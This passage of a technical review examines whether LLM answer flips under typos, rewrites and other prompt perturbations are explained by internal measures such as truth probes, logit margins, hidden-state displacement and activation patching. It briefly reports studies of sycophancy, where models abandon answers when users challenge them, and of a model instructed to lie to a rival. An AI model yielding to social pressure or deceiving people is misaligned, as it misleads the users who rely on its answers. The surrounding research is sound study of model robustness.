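| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Across all four datasets, 38 of the 40 slopes for the non-linear probe were negative, although those for the Gemma models were mostly close to zero. The consistency of this decline is the best evidence for Haller and colleagues' conclusion that brittle representations probably play a key role in brittle benchmark scores, though they allow that there may be other causes.

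Comparing slopes between models is harder. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1. A value like −5.30 must therefore depend on the scale of perplexity, which differs between models. Suppose a perturbation doubles perplexity from 40 to 80 in one model and from 10 to 20 in another, and AUC falls by 20 points in both. The slope is −0.5 points per unit of perplexity in the first model and −2 in the second, so the second model, which predicts text better, appears four times as fragile.

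The same arithmetic may affect the comparison between topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the six MMLU topics with the steepest slopes included professional medicine and three history topics. All six started with a perplexity below 9, while most topics started above 10. Haller and colleagues infer from such results that more training text on a topic may do little to make a model's knowledge of it more robust, but low starting perplexity alone could make these topics look fragile.

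A slope can also be flat because there was little separation to lose. Llama-3.2-1B started with an AUC of 0.59, so the researchers left it out of their comparison of model sizes. The linear probe's slopes for the two Gemma models may have the same problem. On three of the four datasets, they were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which is what a probe stuck at an AUC of 0.5 would produce.

### Do the probes and the answers fail together?

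AUC describes a whole dataset. A fall from 0.96 to 0.76 could mean that all the statements became slightly harder to separate, or that some became impossible to classify while the rest didn't change. Haller and colleagues report slopes by dataset, model, probe and topic, but don't compare the probe's errors with the model's flips question by question. Their results therefore can't show whether the model's answers flip on the same questions where its internal representations fail.

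The closest the researchers come to testing this is comparing all MMLU questions with the ones that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in their original form. The slope was slightly steeper for the correctly answered questions, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the non-linear probe, and −0.67 compared with −0.59 for P(True). It should have been flatter if a correct answer were a sign of a sturdier representation. The correctly answered questions started with a higher AUC, which had further to fall. Still, the ability to answer a question didn't protect its representation, at least on average. The researchers did not check whether the model still answered these questions correctly after the perturbations.

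Topics with the same accuracy can also differ in robustness. Llama-3.1-8B answered 86% of questions correctly in both sociology and high school world history, but the non-linear probe's slope was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for world history. The history items averaged 238 words and the sociology items 22, so length may account for part of the difference.

The published slopes can be used to test whether probes and outputs decline together across models. Ranking the ten models by the non-linear probe's slope and by P(True)'s slope gives a Spearman correlation of 0.85 on MMLU, 0.80 on OpenBookQA, 0.72 on TruthfulQA and −0.12 on True-False. The first three correlations are weaker evidence of a link than their size suggests, because both slopes for a model use the same perplexities, so a narrow range of perplexity steepens both. Models that can't do the task also tend to have flat slopes on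 both measures. Another reason for caution is that the slopes don't correlate on True-False, where the probes work best.

Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest exception. On True-False, its non-linear probe declined about four times as fast as P(True), while in the 3B and 8B models P(True) declined faster. The scale of perplexity can't explain this reversal, because it is the same for both measures within a model. As the Llama models grew from 3B to 70B, the slope of P(True) on True-False flattened from −0.71 to −0.37, while the probe's slope steepened from −0.45 to −1.53. The largest model therefore ranks as the most robust of the three by its outputs but the most fragile by the probe.

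The effect of translation is also harder to explain by unfamiliar text, because translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the probe's AUC more than perplexity would predict. Text can therefore be predictable for a model and still produce hidden states in which true and false statements are hard to separate. Some of the loss may come from translation errors, since a mistranslated name or technical term can make a true statement false.

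### Why a probe can fail when the information remains

A low AUC means that one probe could not separate true statements from false ones at one place in the network. The information may be missing, or it may be in another layer, at another token, or in a form the probe did not learn.

The non-linear probe was meant to reduce the last of these worries. If perturbations had merely changed a straight boundary into a curved one, this probe should have declined more slowly than the linear one. For Llama-3.1-70B, it declined faster (−1.53 compared with −0.98 on True-False, and −5.30 compared with −3.35 on MMLU). A non-linear probe can learn anything a linear one can, so unless it started from a higher AUC, some of the extra decline must come from the way it was trained. Each probe had only five passes over the data, and the 70B model's hidden states are twice as large as the 8B model's, so a probe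 has more weights to learn from the same statements.

The choice of layers also matters. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for every perturbed version. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, but they tried only six (16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end and the last) and skipped more than 40 in the middle. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used layer 56 of the closely related Llama-3.3-70B. Its probe, trained on plain statements, still had an AUC of 0.92 when the statements appeared in a chat layout.

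Researchers usually read the final token because, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains, attention gives it access to all the earlier ones. But the model may not carry the information forward. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a probe on the final full stop of "Boston is in the US." assumes that the model has moved a judgement about Boston to that full stop. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises results from Orgad and colleagues, who found that signals of truth were concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer. In a history item of more than 200 words, those tokens may be some distance from the end.

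Retraining a probe for every condition also has a drawback, because a lower score can come from a change in either the hidden states or the classifier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) compared these two causes in a game. The prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret value, 0 or 1, and told it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the value in conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals.

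A single fixed probe had an AUC between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 versions of the instructions. When a probe was retrained for each version, AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had made the model lose or reverse the truth. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies.

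Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of text, so their probes could not fail in quite this way. But their slopes still combine changes in the hidden states with changes in the probes. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from a fixed probe alongside those from the retrained ones, which would help to distinguish the two kinds of change.

A fixed probe isn't always the better choice, because its performance depends heavily on how the wording changes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction in the hidden states had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on original TruthfulQA questions but only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrased ones. The five models in that experiment had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, so they may not be typical. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much better transfer,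 with an AUC of 0.926 on new questions when the answers began with phrases such as "To be precise". This was a milder test, because adding those phrases didn't change the wording of the answer itself.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that these probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether it is true. If they do, stray punctuation could lower the AUC by making every statement so unlikely that true and false ones are hard to tell apart. The link with perplexity would then be weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

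*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. When a misleading association leads a model to a false answer, its hidden states look much like those behind a correct answer. A typo in a city's name might therefore lower a probe's AUC by interfering with recall, without damaging the stored fact. This failure to retrieve knowledge would still be a kind of internal fragility.

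*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines whether a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers detects which answers are correct or which ones the model judges to be correct. A probe that detected the model's judgement would tend to fail whenever the model's answer was wrong, so a correlation between probe failures and wrong answers would not show that weak knowledge caused the answer to change when the prompt changed.

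### When answers and probes come apart

Negation provides the best evidence that a model's answers can fail while its internal separation of true from false statements stays intact. In tests by Haller and colleagues, negation left the AUC of both activation probes unchanged but noticeably lowered the AUC of P(True).

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined the same gap with 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Retrained probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), but the models' answers were often much worse. Converting the paper's sensitivity scores to AUC gives about 0.71 for OLMo 2's answers and 0.27 for those of Apertus, which tended to rate the false statements as more likely to be true. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 showed no gap, as their answers were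 also perfect.

Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the AUC of the answers to at least 0.99 in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. The probes' AUC stayed at 1, so the information was already available before the answers improved. Activation patching between the base and fine-tuned versions showed that, from about the middle of the network, the improvement was in the hidden states after the statement. But in OLMo 2, much of it appeared earlier, in the statement's own hidden states. The way a model represents a statement can therefore change even when the probe score stays perfect.

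Laubrock also applied probes trained on ordinary statements to the negated ones. The probes' AUC was about 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus before fine-tuning. They had learned to detect whether a city and a country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". A researcher who used only these probes would have concluded that negation destroyed the models' representation of truth.

The opposite case, in which the answer stays the same but the probe fails, is harder to find for factual knowledge. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), who work for a security company, found it with a probe for the user's intent. Ordinary typing errors made the probe less accurate, although the models they tested usually gave equivalent responses. The information was still available, but the original probe read it at a bad point. A probe trained to read the hidden state after a short fixed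 piece of text following the message recovered 95% of the lost accuracy. They tested the probe on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Their measurements of the hidden states suggest why. In three models, a typo rotated the hidden state by 43–56° at the affected token, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Haller and colleagues placed their probes at the end of short True-False statements, often within ten tokens of a random typo. Part of the decline they measured may therefore come from a disturbance that would have faded if more text had followed.

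Models may repair some of this damage. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified neurons that respond to typos and removed them. In one test, accuracy at identifying misspelled words fell to 46%, compared with 61% when the researchers removed random neurons. Accuracy on correctly spelled words also fell, from 91% to 73%, so these neurons do more than repair typos. The paper's method doesn't distinguish attention heads that fix typos from heads that typos damage.

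But a temporary disturbance can't explain all the results, because P(True) also declined. P(True) is measured from the model's output after a fixed question that follows the statement, so the disturbance has more than ten tokens to fade. Yet for Llama-3.1-8B on True-False, P(True) declined more steeply than either activation probe. The perturbations must have affected something the model needed for its judgement, which could be its recall of the fact or its ability to answer the question.

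In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap between probes and answers. They tested 21 models on true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their perturbations changed which other statements counted as true. Some of those statements were about well-known fictional places and objects, and others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

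The measure of stability was the retraction rate, the share of true statements judged true at first but not after the perturbation. For the probes, it stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. For the models' answers, the median was 51–53% for cities and 49–67% for word meanings when the perturbation used invented names. When it used fictional statements, the medians were lower, at 17–34% in the same two areas.

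The two tests perturbed different things, so these figures don't establish that a model's representation of facts stays stable while its answers collapse. For the probes, Dies and colleagues relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the classifier, while the hidden states of the test statements stayed the same. For the answers, they placed 100 of the relabelled statements before each question, which works like a prefix perturbation and would change the hidden states. The model might also treat 100 invented claims as a hint about what should count as true. A direct comparison would require reading the hidden states with those 100 statements in the prompt.

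## Which internal measurements predict that an answer will flip?

To test for a link across questions, researchers need an internal measurement for each question and a record of whether its answer flipped. Haller and colleagues compared whole datasets, but other researchers have compared individual questions, using the margin before the perturbation and the displacement after it. The margin alone predicts flips well in many tests. Displacement can add useful information, but only in some layers, and its size alone can be misleading.

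### How much can a displacement change the answer?

Liu and Chu treat the layers above a chosen point as a function that takes a hidden state and returns the log probability of the correct answer. Let h₀ be the original hidden state, h₁ the perturbed one and δ = h₁ − h₀ the displacement. The gradient g lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. For a small displacement,

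change in log probability ≈ g · δ = |g| × |δ| × cos θ

where |g| and |δ| are the lengths of the gradient and the displacement, and θ is the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so to first order

|change in log probability| ≤ |g| × |δ|

If g is (0.3, 0.4) and δ is (2, −1), the estimated change is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The bound is 0.5 × 2.24, or about 1.1.

The bound can fail when the displacement is large, because the gradient describes the log probability only near h₀. Suppose the correct answer has one rival and a margin of 4, which gives it a probability of 0.982. Near that margin, its log probability changes by only 0.018 per unit of margin. If a perturbation lowers the margin by 6, the first-order bound is 0.11, but the log probability falls by 2.11. The bound is therefore far too low when a confident answer flips.

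Liu and Chu measured both parts of the bound in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, using the 12 prompt templates from *ProSA*. In Llama-3.2-3B, the displacement between two versions of a science question grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose through the layers, as it did in the other models.

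They conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they trained moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. However, they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so no distance could exceed 2. A displacement of 70 must come from unscaled hidden states, which tend to get longer in later layers. Two states of length 10 at an angle of 30° are 5 apart, and two states of length 130 at the same angle are 67 apart. The displacement can therefore grow even if the angle stays the same. It would also help to know how far apart the hidden states of different questions are, since 70 might be small by comparison.

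Typos usually caused larger displacements than changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and paraphrases caused the smallest. This broadly matches Brittlebench, where word-level changes such as typos lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did.

### Does the bound predict prompt sensitivity?

Liu and Chu averaged the bound over each model's layers and compared it with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often a model switches between right and wrong answers. Within each model series, models with a higher bound tended to have a higher score. They call the correlation strong in the abstract but publish no coefficient, only a plot with a fitted line for each series.

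Each series has only two or three models. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, and with three models a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All four lines slope upwards, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to slope either way. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, and six of the 11 models belong to the old GPT-2 and Pythia series. Such weak models do little better than guessing on a test like MMLU, so their scores may partly reflect a preference for certain answer letters.

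Some of the correlation is also built in, because the gradient comes from the same output that determines whether the answer is right. With two possible answers, the relationship is exact. If p is the probability of the correct answer and m is its margin,

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of m

At every layer, a model that gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.6 has a gradient four times as large as one that gives it 0.9, even if their margins respond identically to changes in the hidden states. A high bound may therefore reflect only low confidence in the correct answer. Zhuo and colleagues found that models with more confidence in the correct answer tend to have a lower PromptSensiScore. The bound would have to predict this score better than p does to show that displacement adds predictive information.

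Liu and Chu also tested displacement with activation patching, which copies the hidden state at a chosen layer from a run on one version of a prompt into a run on another. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two versions by an average of 2.49 without patching, a factor of 12 in probability. Patching a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, patching halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and patching at three quarters reduced it to 0.73, a factor of 2. Patching reduced the difference in all 11 models.

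Much of this reduction is unsurprising, because replacing the state makes the two runs more alike, and a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again. Replacing the state after the last layer would remove the difference entirely, whatever the displacement's size or direction. The test confirms that the perturbation affects the answer through the hidden states, but it doesn't show that larger displacements do more harm.

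In another analysis, Liu and Chu found that in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. This variation does not necessarily affect the answer, which depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a template that raised every logit by 5 would add a lot of variation without changing any probability.

### Why the size of a displacement is not enough

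The bound ignores direction, so it can rank displacements in the wrong order. If the margin is 2 and depends only on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector, changing one for one with it, a displacement of (0, 10) has a bound of 10 but leaves the margin unchanged. A displacement of (−3, 0) has a bound of 3 but lowers the margin to −1, which flips the answer.

In a real model, most directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient. The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B contain 5,376 numbers, so cos θ for a random direction is typically about 1/√5376, or 0.014. A random displacement would change the margin by about 1.4% of the maximum its length allows. Actual perturbations don't move hidden states at random, but the calculation shows how loose a bound based on length can be.

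In a 2026 study of rewritten questions, Hu and colleagues compared the effects of moving a hidden state in different directions. They took 72 rewrites that had made Qwen3-32B answer incorrectly and moved the final token's hidden state at layer 54 (of 64) halfway back to its position for the original question. This corrected 51% of the answers. Moves of the same length in random directions corrected 3%, and random moves perpendicular to the first move corrected 2%.

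Making the displacement smaller doesn't necessarily repair an answer either. Hu and colleagues edited Gemma's hidden states at layer 38, using corrections borrowed from other questions and from other kinds of rewrite. They then repeated the edits with a mirrored version of each correction, which moved the state equally close to its original position but reversed the sideways part of the move. Among flipped answers, the mirrored edits reduced the displacement at layer 45 by 2.17 on average, compared with 0.92 for the unmirrored ones. But they repaired 3 answers in 96 attempts, compared with 5 in 96 for the unmirrored edits.

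### Answers with small margins flip first

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines the small numerical errors that arise when a computer stores a model's numbers less precisely. The margin separated the steps at which the chosen token changed from those at which it stayed the same, with a 150-fold difference between the two groups. The size of the error in the hidden states did not separate them.

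*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found a similarly sharp cutoff when Qwen2.5-0.5B processed texts in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 changes occurred where the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, a gap found at only 4.3% of all steps. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing, so random variation between runs cannot explain the 62 changes.

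Rewording a prompt moves the logits much further. Hu and colleagues found that rewriting questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading, changed the margin in Qwen3-32B by 1.1 on average. The change varies from question to question, so there is no sharp cutoff above which answers never flip, but answers with small margins are still the most likely to flip. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on French questions with missing accents, missing apostrophes or keyboard typos. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points at the higher of two intensities, and the flips from correct to incorrect were concentrated in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins.

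Irrelevant text can also shift all the margins together. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that in multimodal models, which take images as well as text, the new margin was approximately a straight-line function of the old one:

new margin = a × old margin + b

The margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If a is 0.8 and b is −1, an old margin of 1 becomes −0.2 and the answer changes from "yes" to "no", while an old margin of 2 becomes 0.6 and the answer stays the same. With these values, "yes" answers change to "no" if their old margins were below 1.25. The change corrects an answer if "no" was right and introduces an error if "yes" was right, so the same irrelevant text can help on some questions and harm on others.

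The margin is less informative when the added text gives the model a reason to change its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a user challenged a model's answer. Such a challenge is not strictly a prompt perturbation, since it can be a reason to reconsider. Across 11 frontier models and about 760,000 replays, the challenge's effect was several times larger when the model had been close to giving the other answer. But questions on which the model had been certain accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected cases.

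Researchers learn little about a model's internal representations from the margin's success at predicting flips, because the margin is just the logarithm of the ratio between two output probabilities. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.80 and its closest rival 0.10, the margin is ln 8, or about 2.1. Anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate it. To study internal fragility, researchers need to measure how much the hidden states improve predictions made from the margin alone.

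### Adding displacement and gain

Hu and colleagues applied six published kinds of rewrite to 500 MMLU questions. Some rewrites rearranged a sentence to emphasize one part of it (as in "It was the acid that dissolved the metal"), and others added a red herring. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, and 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions (8.1%) made it answer incorrectly. Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly, and 185 of the 2,568 rewrites (7.2%) made it answer incorrectly.

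They first tried a direction-sensitive version of the first-order approach. At the halfway layer in Qwen, they used the gradient to estimate how much each displacement would reduce the margin, then divided this estimate by the margin. A ratio above 1 would predict a flip, but the ratio almost never exceeded 1, even though 8% of the answers flipped. Ranking answers by this ratio gave an AUC of 0.683, well below the margin's 0.869. Ranking them by the length of the displacement at that layer gave an AUC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing.

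Later layers were more informative. Hu and colleagues combined the margin on the original prompt with the displacement on entry to a short run of layers and the gain across those layers:

gain = length of displacement on leaving the layers / length on entering them

If the displacement grows from 40 to 60, the gain is 1.5. A logistic regression then combines the margin, displacement and gain into a probability that the answer will flip. A larger margin lowers that probability, while a larger displacement or gain raises it.

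The table gives the AUC of the margin alone and of this combined score.

| Model and test | Flips / rewrites | Margin alone | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original MMLU set | 193 / 2,394 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B, original MMLU set | 185 / 2,568 | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReClor | 15 / 604 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Qwen3-32B, new MMLU questions | 648 / 4,335 | 0.740 | 0.905 |

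Both figures in the first row come from the same protocol. Hu and colleagues fitted the combined score on five kinds of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using different questions, then averaged the results over all six. But they chose the layers (52 to 54 in Qwen and 38 to 45 in Gemma) by looking at flips in the same dataset. The margin requires no such choice, so the comparison favours the combined score. The layer choice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in Qwen, because the score also reached 0.923 when measured up to layer 52 and 0.916 up to layer 56.

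On ReClor, the margin alone predicted flips better than the combined score. Hu and colleagues raised the combined score's AUC to 0.978 by replacing the gain with the displacement on leaving the layers, but they devised that version after seeing the first result. There were only 15 flips, so none of these differences is very reliable. The score also overestimated the average risk, predicting that 10% of answers would flip when only 2.5% did.

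The last row is a better test of the choice of layers, because Hu and colleagues fixed the whole score before applying it to 241 new questions. They generated rewrites, kept those with the highest predicted risk and compared them with low-risk rewrites of the same questions. In the final round, 20.0% of the high-risk rewrites flipped the answer, compared with 2.5% of the low-risk ones. The design disadvantages the margin, because the search deliberately collected both high-risk and low-risk rewrites for each question, and the margin is the same for all rewrites of a question. The result still shows that displacement and gain provide information that the margin does not.

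Comparisons within a single question in the original set also support this. In Qwen, 92 questions had some rewrites that flipped the answer and some that didn't. Hu and colleagues formed 625 pairs from these, each with one rewrite that flipped the answer and one that didn't. The rewrite that flipped the answer had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. Adding the two measurements on a common scale identified the rewrite that flipped the answer in 81% of pairs. The question's difficulty can't explain these results, since both rewrites in a pair came from the same question.

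Some rewrites may have changed the question's meaning. Under a strict standard, an AI-assisted audit of 600 rewrites rejected every example of three of the six kinds of rewrite. The score's AUC was 0.953 on the rewrites that passed and 0.961 on those that failed, so the invalid rewrites don't explain its high AUC. But because the score predicts flips about as well when the rewrite may ask a different question, it doesn't distinguish flips caused by wording alone from legitimate changes of answer.

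A score can also have a high AUC without being able to warn of a flip in advance. Unlike the margin, displacement and gain require running the perturbed prompt through most of the model. After reaching layer 54 of 64, one could run the remaining layers and read the answer. The closer to the output a measurement is taken, the more its success reflects a flip already under way rather than a weakness that existed before the prompt was rewritten.

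### The direction of the change

Two rewrites can have the same margin, displacement and gain but different outcomes. Suppose the margin is 1 and depends only on the first of two numbers. Both rewrites enter the chosen layers with a displacement of (0, 2). One leaves with (1.5, 2) and the other with (−1.5, 2). Both displacements have grown in length from 2 to 2.5, a gain of 1.25, but the first raises the margin to 2.5, while the second lowers it to −0.5 and flips the answer.

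Hu and colleagues tested whether this happens in Qwen. They split the displacement at the layers' output into a part along its original direction and a sideways part. They then took one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question and swapped the directions of their sideways parts, keeping the lengths the same. Giving the failed rewrites the successful rewrites' directions repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%). Random sideways directions repaired about 39%, probably because they also removed the harmful direction. Giving the successful rewrites the failed rewrites' directions made 15 of 44 fail (34%), compared with about 1% for random directions.

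In a more specific experiment, Hu and colleagues edited only layer 54's attention output at the final token. The correction was the difference between this output under the original prompt and under the rewrite. They first tested such corrections on all rewrites, whether or not the answer had flipped, and found no clear average benefit. They then revised their selection rule to focus on failures and finalized it before testing 250 new ReClor questions. The correction repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random changes of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts.

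The correction might have worked just by pushing the model towards the correct letter. To check this, Hu and colleagues presented the answer options in four different orders and also tried corrections taken from other questions with the same correct letter. They kept a question only if Qwen answered its original version correctly in all four orders.

| Correction | Answers repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question in the same order | 16 of 37 (43%) |
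| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

The same-letter corrections helped a little, so part of the effect may come from the letter, but most of it was specific to the question. The sample is small, with 37 failures from only 23 questions.

The failures depended heavily on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four orders, and none did so in all four. A rewrite that destroyed the model's understanding of the question would probably cause failures in most orders. A weak representation could still contribute by leaving a small margin that only some orders erase, but a single flip isn't enough to tell this apart from a problem with matching the answer to its letter.

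Hu and colleagues changed the order of the options but reused the attention output from the original order. Qwen then chose the old letter in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without the edit. These edits were typically about five times as large as the normal corrections, so the effect looks stronger than it would in a fair comparison. A correction that works for one layout can also cause errors in another, so the experiments did not find a single "fragile direction" that applies to every prompt.

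### Predicting sensitivity in physics problems

A probe could in principle detect a fragile answer without comparing hidden states before and after the perturbation. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Cause* with 155 physics problems. Each problem has four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor in a question about kinetic energy. A computer algebra program checks that the detail cannot affect the correct answer, which rules out accidental changes of meaning more reliably than a human or AI reviewer could.

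They called a problem sensitive if the log probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 from the first version to at least one other version, a drop in probability by a factor of at least 1.65. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of the 140 problems in the main test. They then trained a linear probe to predict sensitivity from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. They always tested the probe on a problem it had not been trained on.

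| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe for sensitivity, layer 18 | 0.760 |
| The same probe, after removing what correctness explains | 0.738 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Uncertainty of the next token | 0.727 |
| Probe for whether the answer will be correct | 0.766 |

The first three rows suggest that the hidden state contains information about sensitivity beyond the wording and difficulty of the problem. But the last two weaken the case for a special signal of fragility. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty about the next token did almost as well as the probe (95% interval for the difference, −0.074 to 0.141), and a probe trained only to predict correctness did slightly better. Mishra and colleagues chose layer 18 because it gave the best result of the 28 layers, so 0.760 is somewhat optimistic. A probe that read just one version of each problem reached 0.747, so the result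 doesn't depend on seeing all four versions.

A problem can show sensitivity in this study without its answer flipping. Qwen answered all four versions of the kinetic energy problem correctly, although the log probability of the correct answer fell by 1.03. In a problem about torque, the correct answer was 6.928 newton-metres and the irrelevant detail was another torque of 6.9. The log probability of the correct answer fell by 10, one of the larger drops in the study, but Qwen answered all four versions incorrectly. The probability fell from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁴, so the change would never affect what a user saw.

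The probe also combined different kinds of sensitivity. A probe trained on problems containing an unrelated quantity, such as a temperature, was no better than guessing on problems containing a distracting quantity in the same units as the answer, and vice versa (0.451 and 0.511). On 15 problems written after training, the probe had an AUC of 0.820, partly because it could tell two types of problem apart. Within the two types, which had only five and ten problems, the AUC was 0.67 and 0.69.

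It is also unclear how well the probe would work in a new area of physics. Its AUC was 0.750 when Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas such as thermodynamics, but shuffling the labels 1,000 times gave an average of 0.734. Shuffled labels should normally give about 0.5, so the 0.734 casts doubt on the test itself. Even in the main test, 71% of the held-out problems shared a broad template with training problems.

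### Why these measurements don't score a whole model

Within a model, these results support a link between internal measurements and which answers flip. Answers with small margins flip more often, and the studies of Qwen and Gemma found that displacement and gain in certain layers improve predictions of flips. There is weaker evidence that a model has poor representations of the questions that flip, since the margin is available from the output and the best hidden-state measurements come from late layers.

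If these measurements are turned into a score for a whole model, the scores are hard to compare between models because their scales can differ. Doubling all of a model's logits would double its margins, but with sampling turned off it would not change any of its answers. A model with an average margin of 6 is therefore not necessarily sturdier than one with an average margin of 3. The length of a displacement has a similar problem, because models differ in the typical length of their hidden states.

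Hu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rescaling the measurements with the second model's own values when they applied a score fitted on one model to the other. The score then ranked the second model's rewrites well, with an AUC of 0.900 from Qwen to Gemma and 0.943 in the other direction. But this rescaling removes the average differences between the models, which a general fragility score would have to measure. The most useful layers also differed, at 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen and 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma. When Hu and colleagues used Qwen's relative depth for both models, the AUCs fell to 0.811 and 0.891. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that flipped answers diverged at different layers in different models.

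Some questions are fragile for more than one model, but the amount of overlap depends on the perturbation. Across 378 questions that both Qwen and Gemma originally answered correctly, the two models' fragility under rewriting correlated at 0.44. In the physics study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both sensitive on 25 problems, compared with the 16 expected by chance. With meaningless prefixes, Zhang and colleagues found no such overlap on average. Rewriting may produce more agreement because an awkward new sentence can make the question harder for any model, whereas a prefix leaves the question unchanged.

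The physics probe also transferred poorly between models. A probe trained on Qwen had an AUC of 0.637 on Llama, and one trained on Llama had an AUC of 0.606 on Qwen. When Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's own sensitivity, it worked best on the input embeddings, before the model had processed the prompt. Disabling four attention heads in Qwen removed its sensitivity on a set of 20 problems, but similar interventions had no reliable effect in Llama or a larger DeepSeek model.

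Even the ranking of models by their outputs can depend on what the added text says. Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how models ranked when a user asserted the opposite answer and how they ranked when the user only questioned the original one. An internal measurement that predicted one ranking well would therefore predict the other poorly.

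## Do the methods for locating a failure inside the model agree?

When a typo leads to a wrong answer, it has usually changed the hidden states in every layer of the model. To find the layers responsible, researchers can look for the layer where the hidden state changes most, the layer where copying in the state from the typo-free prompt restores the answer, or the layer where a little extra training prevents the error. These methods often identify different layers, although they should agree if a single weak spot caused the failure.

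### Three maps of one failure

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues ran all three searches on Phi-3.5, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models worked on GSM8K mathematics problems containing one of six kinds of noise: typos, text-scanning errors, stray spaces, switched capitals, speech-like misspellings or homophones. The homophone noise affected 20% of words, and the other kinds affected 5–10% of characters.

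The researchers measured three things at each layer:

- Divergence is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the average hidden states for the original and noisy prompts. It is 0 if the two point in the same direction.
- Patching recovery is the share of failed problems that the model solves after the researchers copy the original hidden state into that layer.
- Adapter gain is the change in accuracy on noisy problems after the researchers train a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) in the five layers around that one, leaving the model's own weights fixed.

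Patching results are hard to interpret unless copying the original state into every layer restores the answer. Labiosa and colleagues therefore treated a model's patching results as reliable only if this full patch restored at least 80% of the failed answers.

| Model | Answers restored by patching every layer | Correlation between divergence and patching recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
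| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

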